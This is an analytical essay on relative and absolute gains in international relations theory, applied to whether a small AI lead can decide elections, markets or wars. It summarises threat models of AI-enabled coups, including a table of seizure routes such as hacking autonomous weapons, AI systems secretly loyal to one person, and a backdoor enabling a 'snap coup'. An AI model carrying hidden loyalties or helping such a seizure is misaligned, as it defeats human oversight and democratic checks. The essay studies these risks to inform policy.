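# Relative and absolute gains from AI in contests for power

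## Absolute and relative gains, and where the distinction comes from

A party makes an absolute gain when it ends up better off than before. It makes a relative gain when its position improves compared with a rival's, which can happen even while both get poorer. Scholars of international relations have argued since the late 1970s over which kind of gain drives states' behaviour. Their argument is relevant to AI because AI may raise incomes and improve medicine nearly everywhere and still give one army or election campaign an advantage over its opponent.

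The Open University's introductory course *China and the USA* illustrates absolute and relative gains with growth rates. In 2010 the Chinese economy grew by 10.4 per cent and the American economy by 3.0 per cent. In the other years in the course's table, which starts in 1990, both economies also grew, and China's grew faster. The United States kept getting richer, but its lead over China kept shrinking. An American official concerned with absolute gains would ask whether a trade deal would leave the United States better off, while one concerned with relative gains would ask whether China would get more out of it.

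A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other side's loss, as in the result of a two-candidate election. An interaction is positive-sum when the gains and losses add up to more than zero, so everyone involved can gain, as in most trade. The same technology can affect both kinds of interaction at once. Suppose two candidates for mayor each have staff who can answer 1,000 voters' questions a week, and both campaigns then start using AI systems to draft the replies. The first campaign now answers 5,000 questions a week and the second 4,000. Both have gained a lot in absolute terms, and voters are better informed too. But only one candidate can become mayor, and if replies win votes, the second may lose a race that used to be even, although their staff now answer four times as many questions as before.

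The first campaign's edge, meaning the amount by which its usable AI capability exceeds its rival's at that moment, is worth 1,000 replies a week. Diffusion, which is both the spread of a capability from its first holder to others and its adoption in their daily work, reduces that edge. The first campaign's lead time is how long the second campaign needs to get the better system and learn to use it. If the second campaign catches up a month before polling day, the edge may not affect the result. If it loses the election and catches up a month later, it has made another absolute gain but remains out of office.

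### Waltz, Keohane and Grieco

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made the case for relative gains in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism. John Mearsheimer, a later realist, sets out the theory's two starting assumptions in *Reckless States and Realism*. The first is that states are the key actors and no higher authority sits above them, a condition realists call anarchy. The second is that the primary motive of states is to survive.

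A state under attack has no police force to call, so it must see to its own security, which depends on its strength relative to that of possible attackers. Wealth pays for weapons, so an agreement that enriches a partner may also arm a future enemy. A state will therefore worry, in Waltz's words as quoted in the Open University course, about "a division of possible gains that may favour others more than itself". Waltz thought that even large gains for both sides would not lead two states to cooperate while each feared how the other would use its new strength. Realists also worry about dependence, since a partner that needs the exchange much less than the other does can threaten to cut it off. Still, on Mearsheimer's account, the states Waltz described have the fairly modest aim of being somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, which improves their chances of survival without guaranteeing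 it.

*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) started from similar premises and came to a more hopeful conclusion. The United States had built the main economic institutions of the postwar world as a hegemon, a state so powerful that others largely followed its lead. By the early 1980s its advantage over Europe and Japan was smaller than in the 1950s, but Robert Keohane argued that cooperation could outlast American dominance, because states with strong enough shared interests can create international regimes, and maintaining a regime is easier than founding one. Regimes are the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in an area such as trade.

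Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony, the rare condition in which each government's policies help the others without anyone having to adjust. He noted that even Adam Smith put security ahead of prosperity, defending England's restrictive Navigation Acts on the ground that "defence is of much more importance than opulence". Cooperation in Keohane's sense begins with actual or potential conflict, and governments achieve it by adjusting their policies to one another, often through negotiation. Each government looks for bargains "that can benefit all parties to the deal, though not necessarily equally", and the dispute that followed was largely about those unequal gains.

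Keohane and his allies saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, and they modelled it with the prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Steven Miller gives a typical set of numbers in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025). If both players cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does, so two players who meet once will both defect and lose 5 each. If they play three rounds and both know the third is the last, they will still defect every time, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, and so neither has a reason to cooperate in the rounds before it. They lose 15 each, whereas they would lose 3 each by cooperating throughout. If the relationship has no known end, the prospect of retaliation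 can make cheating the worse choice. Institutions help by keeping governments in regular dealings with one another and by settling in advance how they will punish a defector.

Each player in this model counts only its own losses. Joseph Grieco attacked that assumption in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that Keohane's school had misread what realists mean by anarchy. The school took it to mean that nobody enforces promises. For realists it also means that nobody prevents one state from attacking another, and better enforcement of promises does not solve that problem. A partner that fully honours a treaty but gains more from it than you do still becomes a stronger potential enemy.

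Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care more about not losing ground than about gaining as much as they can. He concluded that a state that expects its partners to gain more than it does "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment", even if it gives up large absolute gains by doing so (quoted in Lieshout's 1992 *Neo-institutional realism*, a critique that accepts the basic tenets of realism).

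The two schools therefore expect different agreements to succeed. Keohane's school favours small groups, because cheating is easier to spot in them. Grieco thought a larger group might suit states better, because it leaves less room for one partner to gain much more than the others. They also differ over agreements whose benefits spill from one field into another, such as industrial cooperation that also has military value. Keohane's school expects the spillover to encourage a deal by adding to the benefits, while Grieco thought it would discourage one because it could widen the gap between partners' gains. Cooperation on AI would usually involve such spillover, because many AI systems have both commercial and military uses.

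Keohane had acknowledged the problem in 1984, when he wrote that governments may want "positional goods", such as high status, whose value lies in having more of them than others do, and may therefore resist cooperation that benefits everyone. He treated this as one source of discord among several, and observed that trade disputes break out even without this motive because domestic industries demand protection. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a typical state minds a partner's larger gain.

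### Grieco's formula

Grieco put that question into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff from an agreement, W is its partner's payoff, and U is the agreement's overall utility to the state. The coefficient k measures the state's sensitivity to the gap between the payoffs. If k is zero, the state considers only its own payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. If k is positive, a gap in the partner's favour lowers U and a gap in the state's favour raises it. Grieco held that k is always positive, though smaller between allies than between adversaries.

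If an agreement brings the state 10 units and its partner 14, the gap is 4 and U = 10 − 4k. The formula has no rule for when to accept, but Lieshout supplies the natural one, under which a state accepts when U is above zero, refuses when it is below, and is indifferent at zero. The turning point is then k = 10/4 = 2.5. The partner has the same k in the table, so its utility is 14 + 4k.

| k | State's utility | State's decision | Partner's utility | Sum |
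|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | accepts | 14 | 24 |
| 1 | 6 | accepts | 18 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | accepts | 22 | 24 |
| 2.5 | 0 | indifferent | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | −2 | refuses | 26 | 24 |

At k = 3 the state turns down a gain of 10 units, which is the behaviour Grieco set out to explain. An equivalent and more intuitive condition is that a state accepts if its own payoff is more than k/(1 + k) of its partner's. This threshold is two thirds at k = 2 and three quarters at k = 3. Ten is about 71 per cent of 14, so the state accepts the agreement at k = 2 and rejects it at k = 3.

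The last column matters for everything that follows about AI. The two utilities add up to 24 at every level of k, and the algebra shows why:

[V − k(W − V)] + [W − k(V − W)] = V + W

The gap lowers one side's utility by as much as it raises the other's, so the two utilities still add up to the total value of the agreement. The parties can use this surplus, which a zero-sum game would not have. Suppose the partner hands over 0.3 units, which makes the payoffs 10.3 and 13.7. At k = 3 the state's utility becomes 10.3 − 3(3.4) = 0.1, and it accepts. The partner has given up about 2 per cent of its payoff to keep the rest. The gap terms cancel exactly only if both sides have the same k, but the game is not zero-sum even if they differ, because an even split of 12 each closes the gap and leaves both sides better off however sensitive they are to it. The game becomes zero-sum only in the limiting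 case where k grows so large that the state's own payoff stops counting and only the difference V − W matters.

A concern for relative gains, even a strong one, makes states choosy about terms but does not by itself make a game zero-sum. Such transfers are easier with money than with something like a military AI capability, which one side may be unable to hand over in measured amounts.

Lieshout found two faults in the formula. One is that its results can contradict Grieco's own prose. If a state stands to gain 25 units and its partner 60, the written argument implies that the state will refuse. But if k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7(35) = 0.5, so it accepts. Lieshout took this as a reason to reject the formula. It could equally be a reason to prefer the formula to the prose, since a rule against every unequal bargain would exclude many that states actually make, and Grieco himself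 let k vary with the relationship.

The other, more serious fault is that the formula has no term for what happens if the state refuses. Lieshout gives the example of a state that faces destruction by a common enemy and can save itself only through an alliance from which its ally will gain far more. That state will still sign. Zero is the right dividing line only if refusing changes nothing, which seems unlikely between rivals in a fast-moving technology. A government that declines an agreement on AI has to consider what its rival will build without one. It needs to compare U under the agreement with U under the expected alternative, counting the gap in both. Lieshout also argued that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in payoffs.

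### Caring about position and competing for it

In this debate, the claim that an actor cares about its relative position often appears alongside the claim that a contest rewards only relative position. The first is about the actor's preferences, and k measures how much it cares about relative position. The second is about the rules or circumstances the actor faces, and it can be true even when k is zero.

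The candidate for mayor may wish her opponent well and want only the office, but every vote he wins still counts against her because there is only one office, however she feels about him. A government that refuses the 10 units at k = 3 is in a different situation. The agreement would create 24 units of value, and the government refuses it because of how it weighs its partner's share. Reassurance would not help the candidate, but it would be enough to get the agreement signed if it lowered k to 2.

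Miller argues that the whole debate muddles these two things. Realists and liberals present their disagreement as one about what states do, he argues, but they have actually built different preferences into their models. He also maintains that all gains are relative once two sides are dividing something worth fighting over. His example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed in 1962. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill came afterwards. His claim holds for the border, since land on one side of the line cannot also be on the other. It is less convincing as a rule about agreements in general. Miller calls the later benefits of an agreement a "dividend" and doesn't count them, but in trade or medical research those benefits are most of what the parties want.

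The two claims are connected because Waltz's states watch their partners' gains out of concern that they may one day have to fight, not out of a desire for superiority in itself. The outcome of a war depends on relative strength. (War is not strictly zero-sum, since both sides can end up ruined, but only one can hold the disputed ground.) The size of k then depends on how likely such a contest is and how much the gains would matter in it, rather than on the state's preferences. Robert Powell made this argument with a formal model in the early 1990s, and *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) described such contests as ones "where winning is more important than doing well". On this view, a rival's larger gain from AI in crop breeding gives a government little reason for alarm, and much less than the same gain in finding flaws in military software would.

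## The case that a small lead in AI can decide a contest

In the mayoral race, the losing campaign could not undo its defeat by catching up after polling day. Several researchers and AI companies expect AI to produce more situations like this. They accept that AI capabilities spread, but they think a leader can win something important before its rivals catch up.

### How leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

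Cheaper training may not help laggards most. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why with a simple model of compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips performed more operations per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer operations to reach the same accuracy.

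Let i be the dollars a developer invests in compute, b the number of operations that money buys, and p the performance of the finished model, such as its accuracy on test data. Then:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms. Substituting the first expression into the second gives p = f(i), where f(i) = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so the same investment buys more performance each period.

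Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model. The same progress that lets a small developer match last year's best model also lets the largest investors build a better one.

Suppose a small developer spends $1 million on each model and a large one spends $100 million. Each tenfold rise in spending adds 10 points of performance, and so does each tenfold fall in the cost of training. The small developer starts at 10 points.

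| Cost of a given level of performance | Small developer | Large developer | Gap | Gap if performance cannot exceed 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cost | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| One tenth | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| One hundredth | 30 | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| One thousandth | 40 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| One ten-thousandth | 50 | 70 | 20 | 0 |

When costs have fallen to a hundredth of their original level, the small developer can build for $1 million the model that once cost its rival $100 million. By then the rival has reached 50 points. The gap stays at 20 points because of the curve chosen for this example, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the slope of the real curve.

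ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* applied the two effects to V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. The efficiency gains that let DeepSeek reach V3's performance with so few chips would probably also let other companies build more powerful systems on larger clusters.

The table's last column shows what happens when performance has a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from further investment and smaller developers catch up. Usefulness can also have a ceiling, as with an app that responds to a fixed set of voice commands and does not become more useful when it learns to recognise rare words. Rapidly diminishing returns have a similar effect, because each improvement adds less to the leader's advantage.

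The basic model also assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from efficiency gains, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. But the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others. They also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but very few about GPT-4 in 2023. Both tendencies widen the gap. However, a follower can pay for access to a leader's model, download one that its developer has released, or steal one. The basic model therefore explains how a lead can survive diffusion, but we can't use it to predict how long any particular lead will last.

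### Why a marginal advantage might be enough

When the ceiling in the example has narrowed the gap to 5 points, a customer who needs a 35-point model can buy from either developer. A gap of that size may matter much more in a contest. Pilz and colleagues argue that a small advantage can bring outsized benefits when competition is zero-sum. In algorithmic trading, a slightly faster program can exploit a tiny mispricing before its rivals do. In court, each side tries to defeat the other's argument. Entertainment companies compete for a fixed pool of audience attention.

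Trading is the best of the three examples because, although all three contests reward relative performance, a small edge probably changes the outcome much more in trading than in the other two. When two programs pursue the same mispriced share, the slower one may get nothing even if it is only a fraction of a second behind. A slightly better legal argument will rarely save a weak case, and audiences divide their attention among many companies instead of giving it all to the best one. Pilz and colleagues do not estimate these differences, but they note that such markets may still grow as models improve, so the competition can be positive-sum overall even while the leaders take an outsized share.

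Performance ceilings should be rarer in contests than in ordinary tasks. A digit classifier can do no better than read every postcode correctly, but a trading program has to beat competitors that keep improving. Some contests do have ceilings. Two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly will draw every game, even if one has more compute.

A small difference in performance can also produce a large difference in what a model can do. Language models have sometimes acquired abilities such as three-digit addition after only a small increase in compute. If a leader crosses such a threshold first, it may be the only one with a useful capability until costs fall further. It may then keep its position even after it loses its performance advantage. Google, for example, built its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, which made it harder for users to switch to an equally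 good competitor.

### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a higher-stakes contest, for control of a state. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. The report stresses that these capabilities go far beyond those of the systems that existed when it was written.

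They worry partly that armies and governments will adopt AI systems loyal, openly or secretly, to one person. That danger depends on those institutions deploying AI widely. But they also think a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could become dangerous even if few institutions had adopted AI. This second worry is the part of their case most relevant to small leads.

Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and civil servants who can refuse to carry out orders. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI that can replace these people, or outmanoeuvre them, weakens that check. The danger comes from unequal access, because rival groups with equally good AI could still restrain one another.

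Forethought expects that gap to open both between AI projects and inside them. Rising training costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, a government may merge the remaining projects for security reasons, and the first project to automate its own research may advance faster than the rest. Inside a project, managers will probably restrict the most dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. Once AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees will need access to the best models. Outsiders and even most staff might not know how capable those models are.

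The small group could then try several routes to power:

| Route | How the group uses its AI | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weapons production | It designs new weapons and makes them with robots, without employees who might expose the plan | Robots and factories that the group controls |
| Hacking the armed forces | It finds many software flaws at once, disables some autonomous weapons and takes over others | Autonomous weapons in wide military use |
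| Takeover from elected office | It plans campaigns, targets persuasion and finds legal loopholes that weaken courts and legislatures | A leader who already holds office |
| Conventional military coup | It breaks into military communications and makes the coup look certain to succeed | Some support inside the armed forces |

None of these routes requires AI to have spread through the whole economy, but most require some adoption. Hacking autonomous weapons, for example, works only against an army that has them. Even secret production, which does not require the army to adopt AI, depends on machines that can replace factory workers.

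Takeover from elected office comes closest to a pure case of exclusive access, because the leader already has legal authority and the AI supplies mainly advice and persuasion. Forethought says it is unclear how much better than humans AI will become at campaigning, deal-making and political strategy. It still considers the danger serious enough to recommend sharing these capabilities with the public where possible, and otherwise with employees, auditors and members of several political parties. This remedy follows from its reasoning, since wider access reduces the gap without making anyone's AI worse.

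Forethought describes an enormous advantage, in which one person might direct millions of superhuman systems while everyone else used much weaker ones. The lead time may be small, however. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, explain how a short lead could turn into a vast one. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration, driven by AI's own contribution to AI research, that compresses years of advances into months or less.

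On their reading of the central estimates, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. A rival five weeks behind would then lack about a year of progress at today's pace. The calculation rests on limited historical data and assumes that no other bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, slows the work. If it is roughly right, a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

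### The premises behind the argument

These authors study different contests, but their reasoning fits together as a single argument:

1. The contest pays for relative position.
2. A few people can use the edge without waiting for wide adoption.
3. The edge lasts long enough for its holder to use it.
4. Winning brings lasting power.

Pilz and colleagues argue, mainly through their three examples, that relative position is crucial. Forethought can take this for granted, because two groups cannot both have supreme control of the same state. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, also treats relative position as crucial, although in some areas both countries have much to gain from AI without either losing.

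Forethought supplies most of the argument that a few people could use a powerful model effectively. Pilz and colleagues study who can train such a model, not who can use it effectively, and a company that sells AI products still needs customers to adopt them. Anthropic asserts that a regime with a new capability in autonomous targeting or finding software flaws could field it "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for software flaws, since a new model can start searching for them on existing computers. Autonomous targeting seems harder to field that quickly, because an army has to fit the model into its weapons and learn to trust it.

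These authors all give reasons to think an edge could last. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the largest investors stay ahead until they approach a ceiling. Anthropic adds that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and to AI systems that help build their successors. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and wants policies that could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That target suggests that even advocates of staying ahead do not think every lead is large enough. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends on Chinese competitors.

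How long an edge must last depends on what its holder wants to do with it. A group might exploit software flaws within days, but it would need months to run an election campaign and probably longer to build factories. Secrecy helps preserve an edge, because rivals who do not know about it have no reason to hurry. If they find out, they may act before the leader can use it. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke threats or preemptive action from rivals.

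The premise that the winner's power will last is the hardest to satisfy. Forethought argues that a successful coup leader could replace soldiers, officials and eventually close allies with loyal AI systems, and might rule indefinitely. Keeping power this way would require AI to be widely adopted, though seizing it would not. In markets, Pilz and colleagues point out that the costs of switching from an established product can preserve a leader's position. Customers can still leave, however. Anthropic describes the contest between states as ongoing and does not expect a final victory. The loser of an ordinary election also gets another chance, unless the winner uses the office to prevent it.

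### Winning one contest and defeating everyone

A small edge that decides one contest is much less than a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. According to the same essay, people who favour racing to build advanced AI usually use other terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for example, has written of "robust military superiority".

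Suppose three countries have military strengths of 10, 9 and 9. If a slight edge is enough to win a war, the strongest can defeat either of the others one-on-one. But if the two weaker countries fight together and their strengths add up, the strongest faces a combined strength of 18 and would need nearly twice its present strength to win. A contest can therefore greatly reward a small edge without giving the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

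Some authors expect AI to provide that larger advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), whoever held superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme, by threats or military action. The holder might not be a government. An engineer who had hidden a backdoor in the system could take control of it and stage a "snap coup" against the existing political and military authorities.

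These predictions rely on a short lead growing into a very large one, and they remain disputed. Chan and colleagues themselves note that AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and cyber operations, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give societies more time to respond. The spread of capabilities could also preserve checks on power, and progress in fields that favour defence could make relations between states more stable. But a head of state who wants to stay in office illegally only has to overcome the courts, the legislature and whatever part of the army would resist him, rather than dominate the world.

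## The normal-technology view and the charge that it overlooks relative gains

Predictions of a decisive lead assume that whoever has the best AI can quickly turn it into power. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think better models usually take a long time to change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but took decades to have them. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can keep under control. They don't mean that AI is unimportant or that its progress is about to stop.

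### From a new model to an economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its social effects into four stages. Researchers develop a method, and companies build applications from it. Individuals then start using those applications, which is early adoption. Finally, organisations and laws change to make full use of the technology, which is adaptation. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each stage an example, a way to measure progress and some obstacles:

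| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
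| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In legal work, the stages can be far apart. A language model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. A company first has to build a research tool that does not invent cases. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and firms and courts may have to change their procedures. A better model helps the company build the tool but does much less to change those procedures.

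Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative economic effects to take decades even if models improve fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers not to adopt their view because of a disappointing model or drop it because of a breakthrough, since they predict slow effects, not slow research. They similarly argue that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, would leave many limits on an AI system's power in place, because those limits lie outside the system. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

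Their evidence on adoption came mostly from 2024 and 2025. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to about a quarter more output during the hours of use. "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after they appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day.

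In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies that connect AI directly to their own software, and probably misses the heaviest users. By 2026, some companies were writing very little code by hand. The blogger also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and shows little about how much AI may differ from earlier technologies. Both objections are fair, though neither refutes the claim that most organisations change slowly.

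### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that talk of "superintelligence" conflates two parts of intelligence, capability and power. Capability is roughly what a system can do, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they use this distinction to argue that advanced AI would not make human labour superfluous. A very capable model may have little power if people control which accounts, machines and decisions it can reach, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this control to make up a growing share of human work.

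"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. The blogger oliviahelens objects that this is true only by definition, because it counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in the humans who use it. The blogger also doubts that intelligence and power can be separated so easily, since the most powerful people hire the cleverest ones.

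Contests, however, require comparing people who have better AI with people who have worse AI. Both candidates in the mayoral race described earlier gained power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, since each could answer several times as many voters as before. Their definition measures power against the environment rather than against a rival, so it describes an absolute gain. It can work well for studying jobs, but it doesn't account for who won the election.

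### What totals leave out

Critics say the normal-technology view relies on measures of AI's effects, such as GDP and employment, that add up everyone's gains. These totals can look ordinary while control of a market or a government passes from one side to the other.

Suppose two companies each sell $100 million of accounting software a year and together employ 1,000 people. After both adopt AI, their total sales grow by 2 per cent to $204 million, and their total employment grows to 1,020. If they share the growth equally, each sells $102 million. But if most customers choose whichever product is slightly better, one company may sell $180 million and the other $24 million. Total sales and employment are the same in both cases. National accounts would be even less informative about an election, because GDP doesn't measure who wins.

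Average rates of use have the same weakness. If one trading firm in a hundred learned to use a new model well, a survey would barely register the change, even though that firm might be taking profits from the other 99.

Ordinary economic totals can support Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about the economy, but they are not evidence that contests for power have not been disturbed. Narayanan and Kapoor also look beyond totals, and plan to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. This system would show what the best agents can do, but not, by itself, how far one contestant's agents are ahead of another's.

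### Contests for power in the 2025 essay

Narayanan and Kapoor do consider power. Their 2025 essay lists concentration of power as a systemic risk, along with democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than the catastrophes that worry believers in superintelligence, because people and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests. Their view also allows for monopolies. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) summarises it with the examples of railways, Standard Oil and AT&T, where a normal technology produced a winner-take-all market or a powerful monopoly.

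Their remedy also deals with relative position. Like Forethought, they see wider access to powerful AI as one way to keep power from becoming concentrated.

The essay leaves out the mechanism that Forethought and others fear, in which a brief technical lead decides a contest before the rest of society can respond. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the systemic risks they describe mainly to the existing course of capitalism and compare them with the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution. That comparison fits a company that grows richer over twenty years better than it fits a candidate who has a better AI model for the last three months of a campaign.

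Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the problem of relative gains in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they discuss law and scientific research. They argue that competition in these fields is so strong that AI's productivity gains feed arms races and produce little value for society. For instance, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many motions, the judge has twice as much to read and neither side is nearer to winning. Their concern here is the waste. If one side had better AI, there might be just as much waste, but the case might also end differently.

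The essay acknowledges military AI as an area of concern but openly sets it aside. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) quotes its remark that military AI has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". The omission is not an oversight, but it excludes war, the contest that mattered most to Waltz and Grieco, so the essay cannot be used as evidence that a small military lead would be harmless.

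Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss arms races outside the military. They expect these to be sector-specific and want each sector's regulators to deal with them. They observed that the United States and China were competing mostly to develop models, and that neither was rushing to adopt AI recklessly. In these passages they worry that competitors will neglect safety, but one side could still lose a race in which nobody did.

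### Thompson's objection and the reply

The journalist Derek Thompson raised part of this problem with them in May 2026. He accepted their account of the economy so far. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

Thompson's doubts were about what might happen next. If AI began to improve itself, he wrote, the first country to reach that point "might gain a durable advantage", both in global power and economically. He reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had forecast a 60 per cent chance of self-improvement by 2028. Thompson also argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers do not foresee, and that this compels governments to adopt extraordinary regulations, including limits on what companies may sell.

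Narayanan and Kapoor answered in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. They first separated two arguments that readers often merge. Their prediction about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. The misuse argument depends on how much resilience society builds and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

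Narayanan and Kapoor accept here that attackers, at least, can use an advantage in AI before the technology spreads widely, which is an important concession to the view that small leads matter. Someone who fears a hostile state's hackers will find little reassurance in their reasons for expecting slow change in hospitals and factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about defence. Programmers have long had fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and other automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. These tools were freely available to everyone, including attackers, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were protecting. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough and that teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They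 also expect real danger for schools, hospitals and power grids that have weak defences today.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether extraordinary regulation would work. They use the term for measures that act on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal democratic procedures. Controls on nuclear weapons were costly but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Some companies sell access to their best models, and others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They therefore estimate that the public is "at most a few months" behind the frontier. If restrictions can gain only a few months, they argue, governments should use the time to build resilience.

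Most of the reply concerns criminals and terrorists who might misuse AI. It says less about Thompson's point about global power, which concerned which country would get there first. Narayanan and Kapoor say that hostile states can match frontier capabilities within months. They also call export controls on chips a modest measure, since countries routinely restrict sensitive exports to keep a lead in innovation. They thus treat relative gains between states as an ordinary aim of policy, but do not estimate how much such a lead would be worth.

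The fact that rivals are catching up today also does not settle Thompson's case, because he asked what would happen if self-improvement made the leader accelerate. Their earlier answer was that bottlenecks outside the AI system would still hold the leader back. That answer is persuasive for an economy full of regulated industries, but less so for a state that wants to use the system for cyberattacks, since they say themselves that attackers can skip many of those bottlenecks.

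### A few months, and help for the loser

A gap of a few months matters more in some contests than in others. If both candidates for mayor can buy the same public model on the same day, a company's better, unreleased model doesn't affect their race. One candidate may use the public model better, but neither has an edge in access. Wide availability is a good answer to the problem of relative gains in such cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for it.

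The gap matters when one contestant has access that the others lack, as a developer, its government or a favoured customer might. A three-month delay is short for a regulator who wants to keep a dangerous capability from criminals permanently, but it can cover the whole final stretch of an election campaign. The same estimate can therefore show both that restrictions are brittle and that a temporary lead lasts long enough to use.

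Resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, has a similar limit. A hospital that restores its records after a cyberattack loses time and money but can go on treating patients. A candidate who narrowly loses an election can't recover the result in the same way. The distinction between offence and defence doesn't help her either, because both campaigns are trying to do the same thing, so giving everyone better tools doesn't favour a defender.

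However, a resilient democracy can limit what the winner gains. A free press can expose abuses, courts can block illegal orders, and the loser can run again in four years. This resilience doesn't make the contest less decisive, but it lowers the stakes, which weakens the premise that winning brings lasting power. Resilience does less for a company that goes bankrupt before it can catch up, though customers may still benefit if competition authorities keep the market open to new firms. It may do very little for a state that has lost a war.

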